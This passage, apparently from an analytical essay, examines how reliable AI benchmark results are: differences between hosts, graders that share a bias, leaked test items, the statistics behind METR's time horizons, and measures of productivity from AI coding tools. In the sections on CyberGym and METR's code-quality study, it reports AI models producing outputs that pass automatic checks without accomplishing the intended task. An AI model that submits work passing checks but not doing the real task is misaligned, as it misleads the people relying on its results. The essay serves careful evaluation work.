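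Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, the scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. That is much more disagreement than Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond, but many of those organisations probably used different prompts, scaffolds or limits. GPQA Diamond is also unusually easy to reproduce because it consists of fixed questions with four possible answers.

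### One model on several hosts

Anyone can run an open-weight model, and many evaluators pay a hosting company to do it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026) found that hosts offering the same models can differ in the variants they run and the length of text they accept. Epoch AI tested whether the choice of host affects scores by running several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. Scores differed between hosts for every model, but by more for some than others.

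Most of the causes were technical faults that had little to do with how well the model could answer science questions. Some hosts returned errors when they received too many requests. Others sent back empty answers, or cut answers off before the limit they advertised. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's service through an intermediary called OpenRouter, the reasoning setting for gpt-oss was not passed on, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts also had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with an older model, which matters because evaluators usually hurry to test new models.

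Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. That makes sense in a test of hosts, since a customer would get no answer either. In its regular evaluations, Epoch normally reruns failed requests before reporting a score, because those evaluations are meant to measure the model's ability to answer the questions.

A hosting fault can also change a score without producing an error message. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison relayed Microsoft's explanation for gpt-oss-120b's notably low score of 80% on Azure. Some of Microsoft's servers were running old software that ignored the reasoning setting and handled every request at medium effort. An evaluator who requested high effort from those servers would have recorded the correct model, prompt and setting, but tested the model at medium effort. Microsoft has since fixed the problem.

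### What a rerun can show

If a second evaluator reruns the first one's protocol on the same pinned model and the scores differ by more than repeated runs normally do, something differed in the execution or the hosting. Both evaluators used the same tasks, grader and definition of success, so there is no reason to think they measured different quantities. The gap alone doesn't show whose score is wrong, but the evaluators can compare logs, as the three institutes did. They may find that the target was not the same after all, as on Azure, which is still a fault to fix if both meant to test the model at high effort.

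Agreement between the scores shows that the result is reproducible. It doesn't show that the result is right, because evaluators often reuse the same tasks, graders and code. Let q be the true value of the measurand, s a bias that both evaluators share, and e₁ and e₂ their separate errors. Then

x₁ = q + s + e₁ and x₂ = q + s + e₂, so x₁ − x₂ = e₁ − e₂.

The shared bias cancels out of the difference, so two scores can agree perfectly however large it is.

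CyberGym, a computer security benchmark, probably has a bias of this kind. An agent has to write an input that triggers a particular known flaw in a program, and an automatic grader checks whether the input crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examined 1,286 inputs by the model GLM-5.3 that had passed this check. It judged that 89 of them did not reproduce the intended flaw and that the evidence for another 10 was insufficient. Excluding all 99 lowered the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. Other researchers have not yet confirmed these judgments. If they are right, laboratories could rerun the benchmark with its usual grader and agree on a score that is several points too high.

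Different graders can share a bias too. In the fraud and privacy tests of the third international exercise, two AI models judged whether agents had behaved safely. They disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, and for most languages they were more lenient than the humans. If one institute had used the first judge and another the second, both could have overestimated how safely the agents behaved, and their similar scores would have given false reassurance.

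### Making a replication more independent

A replication is more independent when it replaces parts that evaluators would otherwise share. Running the weights on different hardware can expose a hosting fault, and writing new code can expose a mistake in how the old code reads answers. Human graders can catch answers that an automatic grader wrongly accepts, as METR's maintainers did. New tasks can reveal that the old ones contained errors or had leaked into the model's training data. It also helps if the second team can't compare its result with the first until it has finished its analysis, as with NIST's sealed envelope.

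Agreement between evaluators is more persuasive when they use different tasks or a different grader. But each change also makes disagreement harder to interpret, because it may change what is being measured. So it makes sense to start with an exact rerun and then replace one part at a time.

Imagine that a second laboratory reruns GLM-5.3 on CyberGym with its own hardware and gets 85%. It then has experts check the accepted inputs, and the score falls to 79%. Only the grading changed, so it accounts for the six-point difference, which is an error if the benchmark is meant to measure whether agents can reproduce particular flaws. The laboratory then writes a new set of tasks to the same specification, and the model scores 60%. The old tasks may have leaked, or the new ones may be harder. To help decide between these explanations, the laboratory could have security experts attempt both sets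 and compare how long they take. Another exact rerun of either set would not help.

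## Where should the gap grow if a given explanation is right?

In the imagined rerun of CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 79% on the old tasks and 60% on newly written ones. Either the old tasks had leaked or the new ones were harder. The laboratory could test an older model that finished training before the old tasks were published. That model can't have seen them, so if its score also drops by about 19 points, the new tasks are probably just harder. If it does equally well on both sets, a leak becomes much more plausible. Astronomers reasoned similarly when they checked whether the suspected crowding error in the Hubble constant grew with distance.

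The strength of such evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed pattern under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the laboratory thinks the older model's score has a 90% chance of dropping if the new tasks are harder, and a 15% chance if the old ones leaked. A drop would then favour harder tasks by 6 to 1. If the drop were equally likely under both explanations, the ratio would be 1, and the drop would not be evidence for either.

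A pattern is much better evidence if the evaluator predicted it before seeing the scores. Someone who tries twenty independent ways of splitting the tasks has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one difference that passes the usual 5% test, even if no real differences exist. A prediction that gives the direction and rough size of the pattern is also less likely to come true by luck.

| Explanation | Where the gap should be larger | What else could cause this pattern |
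|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | Public or old items | The public items happen to suit the model |
| Weak grader | Larger or less fully specified tasks | Larger tasks require additional skills |
| Budget too small | Long tasks, until the budget is raised | Long tasks are harder at any budget |
| Distinct quantities | Tasks where the two properties come apart | A method error affects only those tasks |

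Some of these predictions need more detail before anyone can test them, because a fault such as a weak grader can make scores too high or too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark that uses hidden tests, are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject working code. Others check so little that incomplete code passes. These faults push the average score in opposite directions and can partly cancel. An evaluator who suspects the grader should therefore sort the tasks by fault, then predict that human reviewers will accept more code than the strict tests do and less than the lax tests do.

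METR's two studies of grading fit the prediction about task size, since reviewers rejected a larger share of the passing solutions in the study with larger tasks. But the studies also differed in how they treated missing tests, which counted against every passing solution in the earlier study and which METR told the maintainers to ignore in the later one.

### A drop on private tasks

METR's time horizon test has 228 tasks, of which 34 have public descriptions and solutions that come with a request not to train on them. If a model learned some of these solutions in training, its time horizon should fall when METR leaves out the public tasks.

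In March 2026 METR reported that when it does, most models' time horizons change by no more than 5% to 10%, and some rise. But Claude Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

This looks like a leak. To find out which tasks were responsible, METR compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that the older model had not always completed. Almost all of the improvement came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks. On the four RE-Bench tasks with room for improvement, the average success rate rose from 25% to about 97%.

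All five RE-Bench tasks are public, as the leak explanation requires. But they also all involve optimisation, such as making a program faster or a model more accurate, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at that. Removing the public tasks removes all of RE-Bench, so both explanations predict the same drop.

The remaining public tasks are little help in choosing between the explanations. Opus 4.5 already succeeded on every attempt at 28 of the 34, so a leak could not have improved Opus 4.6's results on those. Outside RE-Bench, only two public tasks had room for improvement. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from zero to 83% on one and stayed at zero on the other.

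METR therefore had to rely on other evidence. Anthropic said it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. The model had also done well on optimisation tasks in Anthropic's own tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a summary of the model's results, describes one case in which the model made a piece of code run 190 times as fast. This evidence makes skill the more likely explanation, although simple checks could miss partial memorisation.

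If skill is the explanation, neither time horizon is wrong, because they describe the same model on task mixes with and without RE-Bench. METR could test this with new, private optimisation tasks of similar difficulty. Opus 4.6 would stay near 97% on them if skill explains its score, but would fall back towards its predecessor's 25% if the explanation is a leak.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. *Benchmark Contamination* summarises the relevant part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the CharXiv questions and answers were in the company's training data, so Anthropic wrote altered versions of 100 questions. Models that relied on memory should have done worse on these than on the originals, but every model did slightly better. The altered questions may have been a little easier,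 which could hide a small effect of memory. Anthropic couldn't easily write equivalent questions for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, and left the MMMU-Pro score out of the report.

### A gap that widens for newer models

The 24-point gap between automatic tests and maintainers' judgments seemed larger for newer models. METR estimated that it widened by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. That might mean models are improving faster at passing tests than at writing usable code.

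The evidence that the gap is widening at all is modest. Compare two hypotheses, that the gap really widens by 10 points a year and that it doesn't widen. If the error in METR's estimate follows a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio is

exp(½[(9.6/5.5)² − ((9.6 − 10)/5.5)²]) ≈ 4.6.

Someone who had considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now give widening a probability of about 82%. Even this overstates the evidence for widening, because 10 points a year is almost exactly the rate that best fits the result. If someone had predicted only that the rate would be between 0 and 30 points a year, with every value equally likely, the ratio would be about 2, because most rates in that range fit the result poorly.

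METR repeated the analysis using only models that were the best available when they came out. This excluded one of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5. The estimate fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, and the same formula gives a ratio of 0.94, which is no evidence either way. The other four are Anthropic's, and METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality, so part of the original trend may reflect a difference between companies.

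The trend also varies between projects. The gap widened by 21.4 points a year for Sphinx and 23.7 for pytest, but narrowed by 12.1 for scikit-learn. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.5 points, so the trends are spread about 2.1 times as widely as those errors predict (the Birge ratio). Chance alone would produce a ratio that high about once in 70 times. Each project had its own maintainers, so the variation could come from the reviewers as well as from the code.

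The gap can widen without the tests getting worse at catching bad code. Suppose maintainers would always reject half of the solutions that pass the tests. A model that passes 30% of the tasks would then have a gap of 15 percentage points, while one that passes 66% would have a gap of 33.

The rise in test scores is large enough to explain METR's whole trend. Out of about 95 issues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 30 according to the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63. A line fitted to all five models' scores rises by about 28 points a year. METR's adjusted gap averages roughly 43% of the test score, so if that percentage had stayed constant, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR's estimate of 9.6. To learn whether tests are becoming less reliable, evaluators should therefore track the ratio of the two scores as well as the difference.

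Five models are too few to measure that ratio's trend well. The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalyses the maintainers' acceptance rates by leaving out one model at a time, fitting a line to the other four and predicting the missing rate. A flat line had a smaller average squared error (0.0100) than a rising one (0.0129), and the author concludes that models had not become better programmers for over a year.

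If acceptance rates were flat while test scores rose, the share of bad passes would be growing quickly. But with only four noisy points, a flat line can easily predict better than a sloping one even if the true rates are rising. METR's data are compatible with a wide range of trends in the ratio.

### From code to releases to downloads

If several measures of programmers' output track the same quantity, a new tool should change them all by about the same percentage. If they track different quantities, the percentages should differ most where something other than the tool limits one of those quantities.

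*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI coding tools. Programmers write lines of code, organise them into files and save their changes in batches called commits. They then submit pull requests, which ask for changes to be merged into a project, and eventually publish releases. AI does much of the writing, but people still do most of the reviewing and decide what to release, so the benefit of AI should shrink at the stages closer to release.

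Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The table gives the estimated changes in weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches.

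| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The study's headline comparison is between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. The commit figure includes commits by autonomous agents, which work without supervision. The release figure doesn't include any effect of those agents because they can't release software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without autonomous agents, commits still rose by about 145%, so this mismatch accounts for little of the difference.

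Demirer and colleagues also modelled how a gain passes from one stage to the next. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If AI multiplies output at one stage by G and human effort stays the same, their fitted model multiplies output at the next stage by

G′ = (0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

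Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula repeatedly from there gives factors of 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits and, after further steps, 1.09 for releases. The measured factors were 1.51, 1.36 and 1.10. Under the formula, the number of files can rise by at most 59%, however many lines AI writes.

The researchers chose the formula's two parameters to fit the autocomplete results, so the close match is not a successful prediction. They then applied the same formula to agents. If supervised agents helped only with writing lines, commits should have risen by about 32%, but they rose by 109%. For autonomous agents, the formula is nearly right for commits but predicts a rise of about 20% in pull requests, which actually rose by 72%. Autonomous agents open pull requests themselves, so a larger effect at that stage makes sense, but the model does not predict how much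 larger it should be.

Several other explanations could produce some of the same pattern:

- AI may write wordier code. This would inflate the number of lines, but it doesn't explain why releases rose less than commits.
- Developers may adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that don't use AI, and found much smaller effects at every stage. Those effects also shrank somewhat along the chain, so part of the pattern may have nothing to do with AI.
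- The estimates for releases cover different people. They include only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, about a quarter of the autocomplete users. If these developers were unusually active, their gains would tend to be smaller, since autocomplete raised commits by 85% among the least active quarter of developers and 21% among the most active. The researchers report that the pattern holds at different levels of activity, which makes this a less likely explanation of the whole difference.
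- Releases may simply lag behind code. The effect on releases grew gradually, and 30 weeks may be too short to see all of it. If delay is the main cause, the gap should close with time. If human review is the main cause, the gap should last until AI takes over more of that work.

None of these makes commits a good substitute for releases when measuring what AI contributes. Claims about AI companies' own work have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Code output could have risen eightfold while productivity rose somewhat more than twofold.

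Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the additional software. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months. The researchers used ratings because they couldn't observe downloads on Apple's store, but downloads of new apps on Google's store were also roughly flat. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. These figures cover all developers, including those who don't use AI, so they show a change over time rather than the effect of adopting a tool.

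The new apps may be worse, or users may have too little time and attention to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations with their data, but one could test them by having reviewers rate a random sample of apps from 2023 and 2026 without knowing when each came out. If quality is the problem, the newer apps should get lower ratings. If attention is the problem, newer apps should attract fewer users than older apps with the same ratings.

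## How much of an estimate comes from the statistical model behind it?

METR's time horizon depends on an assumed curve, much as cosmologists' Hubble constant of 67 depends on an assumed model of what the universe contains. An AI agent passes or fails repeated attempts at 228 tasks, and a statistical model converts those results into a length of time, such as 12 hours. METR publishes its data and code, so other people have been able to alter the statistical model and see how much the estimate changes.

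### From passes and failures to hours

METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first gives each task a length, usually by timing skilled professionals and taking the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

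METR then assumes that an agent's probability of success, p, depends on the task's length, t, through a logistic curve:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t), which is the same as p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

Here p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the odds are even when t equals h. The slope, β, sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length divides the odds by 2^β. METR chooses h and β separately for each AI model, using the values that make the observed results most probable.

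The 80% horizon comes from the same two numbers. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (h/t)^β = 4, and

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Take a 50% horizon of 12 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. With a slope of 0.8, it is about 2.1 hours. The two curves behind these figures are nearly the same:

| Task length | Success rate, slope 0.6 | Success rate, slope 0.8 |
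|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.5% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 81% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 32% |

The two curves never differ by more than seven percentage points, so it takes many tasks to tell them apart, yet one gives an 80% horizon nearly twice as long as the other. METR warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate, because two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. An AI model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, since the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

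A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

### When better results shorten the horizon

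METR tested how much these assumptions matter in March 2026. In one check, it edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's results, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Failures on tasks with a very high predicted success rate strongly affect the fit of the logistic curve. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood, the measure of fit that METR maximises, by ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails easy tasks, so the fitted curve has to be shallow enough to give those failures a higher probability. A shallow curve also declines slowly across the hardest tasks, where there are few tasks to constrain it, so it reaches 50% later.

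Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suggests that one slope fits badly because the shortest tasks are single actions, while a long task resembles many such actions in sequence. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps in a row 61% of the time, but at 98% per step it does so only 36% of the time. Success on long tasks should therefore change much more steeply with ability than success on short ones, so a single slope fitted to both would be too shallow for long tasks and too steep for short ones.

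Some of METR's early estimates had a similar problem in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but got a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

METR also found that its software had mistakenly been penalizing steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. This was a method error, because METR was not trying to measure a horizon that included the penalty.

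Several curve shapes are defensible, and METR tried about a dozen. Some capped the success rate on easy tasks at 99.5%, some declined more gradually, and some let the data determine the shape. Across these curves, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about two.

METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the AI models predicted best. METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6 with that curve, well below the 12 hours it had published. This is at least some evidence that 12 hours was too high, though predicting results across the whole suite is not quite the same as locating one point near its upper end.

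Nguyen and Fithian went further and dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They fitted a flexible rising curve to the results of 26 AI models. It scored better than the shared-slope version on all twelve of their measures of prediction, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The estimates changed most for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates lie outside METR's original 95% intervals.

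### Errors in the human times

A time horizon can be no more accurate than the task lengths it is based on. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. A METR statistician, commenting on an outside analysis, said that about five of the 30 longest tasks have been timed.

Noise in the task length estimates probably makes the best AI models' estimated horizons too long. If many lengths are wrong by random factors, the tasks that appear longest will mostly be ones whose lengths were overestimated. An agent that solves a "20-hour" task may have solved one that takes 10 hours.

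METR can't remove the noise in its task lengths, so it estimated the effect of that noise by adding more. It multiplied the task lengths by random factors, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The shared-slope estimate fell less, from about 8.4 hours to 7 hours 51 minutes. The gap between the two estimates shrank from more than three hours to 13 minutes, which suggests that much of it came from noise. But the extrapolation is uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR couldn't rule out any correction from 0% to 60%.

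*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included failed human attempts in the human times, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The dispute is partly about error and partly about what "human time" means, because the time taken by people who succeed and the time a typical professional would need are different quantities. METR's choice of average is also a convention. METR estimates that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the human times by about 25%.

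The rate of growth is much less sensitive to these choices. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too. The factor cancels when one horizon is divided by another, so the doubling time doesn't change. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although an error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

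An error that grows with task length does not cancel out of the doubling time. For example, METR may have found faster people for the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. If measured lengths are proportional to the true lengths raised to a power a, measured horizons are related to true horizons in the same way, and the measured doubling time is the true one divided by a. With a = 0.9, a measured doubling time of 4 months would mean a true doubling time of 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this kind of error without more data from METR.

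### Which tasks are in the suite

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty:

| Source | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two either way | Not given separately |
| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Noise in human times | Down by about 30%, possibly 0% to 60% | Up by about 20%, possibly 0% to 50% |

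METR defends its estimates by saying that reasonable choices of analysis generally leave them inside the published intervals. This is true for the newest AI models but not very reassuring, because the intervals are so wide. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of the alternative analyses also lower the 50% horizon, so their effects don't cancel out. When METR corrected for noise and also used only its private tasks, which leaves out the RE-Bench problems that Opus 4.6 does so well on, four different curves gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, right at the bottom of the interval.

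METR's bootstrap only redraws tasks from the existing suite, so its intervals reflect how much the estimate depends on which software tasks were included, but not how it would change with tasks unlike any in the suite. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at its screen. This difference doesn't mean either horizon is wrong, because the two describe different work.

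The suite also has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. When METR (2026) last expanded it, in January, the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five last 16 hours or more. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. With only five tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, before allowing for errors in the task lengths. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

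In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the tasks that call for judgment, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

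Longer tasks should relieve the shortage, but they may not extend the existing scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with human time at the same rate beyond the current 30-hour limit. If the new tasks also require a different mix of skills, a 40-hour horizon on the new suite may not be comparable with a 12-hour horizon on the old one.

### Two horizons with different definitions

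Most of the fits so far estimate the same quantity, the 50% horizon, so the differences between them reflect uncertainty about method. A fit that uses a different definition of the horizon estimates a distinct quantity.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different definition. Its horizon is the longest task on which an AI model succeeds more often than the people METR paid to attempt the same tasks. Those people have a success curve too, with its own 50% horizon h₀ and slope β₀. The two curves cross where (h/t)^β = (h₀/t)^β₀, which gives

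ln t = (β ln h − β₀ ln h₀)/(β − β₀).

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes and the human horizon is 98 minutes, but human success declines more slowly as tasks get longer. The two success curves cross at about four and a half hours, and humans do better on tasks longer than that.

By this definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. At those rates, the first grows roughly 80-fold in a year and the second 3.4-fold. Both rates could be correct, because an AI model can overtake a particular group of people on longer and longer tasks while its own success rate on those tasks rises slowly, especially if the people's success rate is low.

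The crossing point, however, is much harder to estimate. The formula divides by the difference between the human and model slopes, so the result grows without limit as that difference approaches zero. The human slope is 0.38 per doubling of task length. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a slope of 0.58 and a crossing point of 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slope of 0.40, which puts its crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking this figure literally.

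METR has played down its human success rates because people had too little incentive to finish long tasks. Its curve implies that people would succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded at 50% of them, Opus 4.5's crossing point would fall to 35.9 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4. So although the proposed horizon is a sensible quantity, METR's human data aren't yet good enough to measure it, or even to establish which of these two models has the longer horizon.

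80% horizons can also differ in a less visible way, because the term has two definitions. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which the model succeeds on 80% of all tasks of that length. For example, a model might succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, 98% on a much easier one and 20% on a much harder one. If the three tasks are the same length and equally common, the overall success rate is only 66%. The overall rate is lower because a success rate can be at most 20 points above 80% but as many as 80 points below it. The effect disappears at 50%, because success rates of 94%, 50% and 6% still average 50%.

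*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had published about 15 minutes. The author concluded that METR had measured the typical horizon and overstated the more useful marginal one by an order of magnitude.

METR's researchers replied that their curve is closer to the marginal version, because they fit it to all the tasks at each length without first finding an average difficulty. The critic conceded that METR's horizon is not the typical one, but doubted that it is the marginal one either. METR's statistician had built a model of the marginal horizon, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. A likely reason for the remaining gap is that the critic treated errors in the experts' estimated times as real variation in difficulty.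 The alleged error was therefore partly confusion about which definition METR's number fits and partly a disagreement about noise.

### Straight lines and exponentials

People can agree on which AI models are better but disagree about how much better. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from about 50 benchmarks into one number per AI model. On a graph, the index rises in a nearly straight line, while time horizons in hours curve sharply upwards. Lewis argues that both graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

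The equations show why. Epoch AI models the score of AI model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong AI models from weak ones. METR's curve can be written as σ(β(ln h − ln t)), so the logarithm of the horizon, ln h, plays the same role as C in Epoch AI's formula. If three successive AI models had index values of 100, 110 and 120 and horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, the index would rise steadily and the horizon exponentially, without any disagreement about the data or the order of the models. Lewis finds roughly this pattern in METR's own results, where the horizon doubles with each additional six percentage points of tasks completed.

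It is not obvious that equal distances on either scale mean equal gains in capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to horizon length, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers absurd. Epoch AI's scale avoids this result, but its intervals depend on assuming that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, and other curves can fit about as well.

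I think hours are still the better unit for some claims. Time has a true zero, so a horizon of 719 minutes is about 2.5 times as long as one of 293 minutes. But it doesn't follow that the model with the longer horizon is 2.5 times as capable.

Nguyen and Fithian's fit raises a similar problem within METR's own plot. In their fit, difficulty barely increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on a logarithmic axis.

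Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched the horizons from the shared-slope logistic curve almost exactly. Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons matched that curve's horizons less closely. The familiar plot may therefore track ability well while getting some of the lengths in hours wrong.

The choice of scale matters most for claims about acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and Epoch AI's index also rises faster from around then. Lewis suggests that both results could share an artefact, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Many of the benchmarks that entered the index from 2024 test reasoning, and they separate AI models more sharply than older benchmarks do. METR's suite has a similar transition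 between its very short tasks and longer ones. Steady progress across such a transition could look like acceleration. But reasoning models also arrived in 2024, so a real acceleration would produce much the same pattern, and Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic depends on a scale in the same way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and cites a doubling of Anthropic's pace on Epoch AI's index. If the index rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, but each of the later points represents half as much capability, progress has not accelerated. METR also had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment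 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Curves that agree only about the past

Forecasts add one more curve, for how horizons grow over time. The reanalysis that compared typical and marginal horizons also fitted four growth curves to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts for the 50% horizon were far apart. The table gives the average forecast and 95% interval for three of them:

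| Growth curve | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law in the logarithm | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

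The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either length. Each interval assumes its own curve is right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

METR favours an exponential. Its 2025 paper found that an exponential fitted horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. One of its researchers also objected that the reanalysis had used only recent AI models, and expected the older ones to rule out some of the curves. With the older models added, the four curves still fitted about equally well, though none closely followed the change of pace around 2024.

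The evidence for a growth curve can also depend on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares an exponential with a hyperbola, using a standard method that penalises extra parameters. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential got 55% of the weight and the hyperbola 45%. For the horizon based on human success rates, the hyperbola got 99%. The author cautions that these weights are sensitive to which AI models are included.

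METR is more confident in the long-run growth rate than in any single horizon, and the small effect of most changes to the human times supports that. But the rate could still change, however well it has been measured in the past. METR notes that one assumption about this in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

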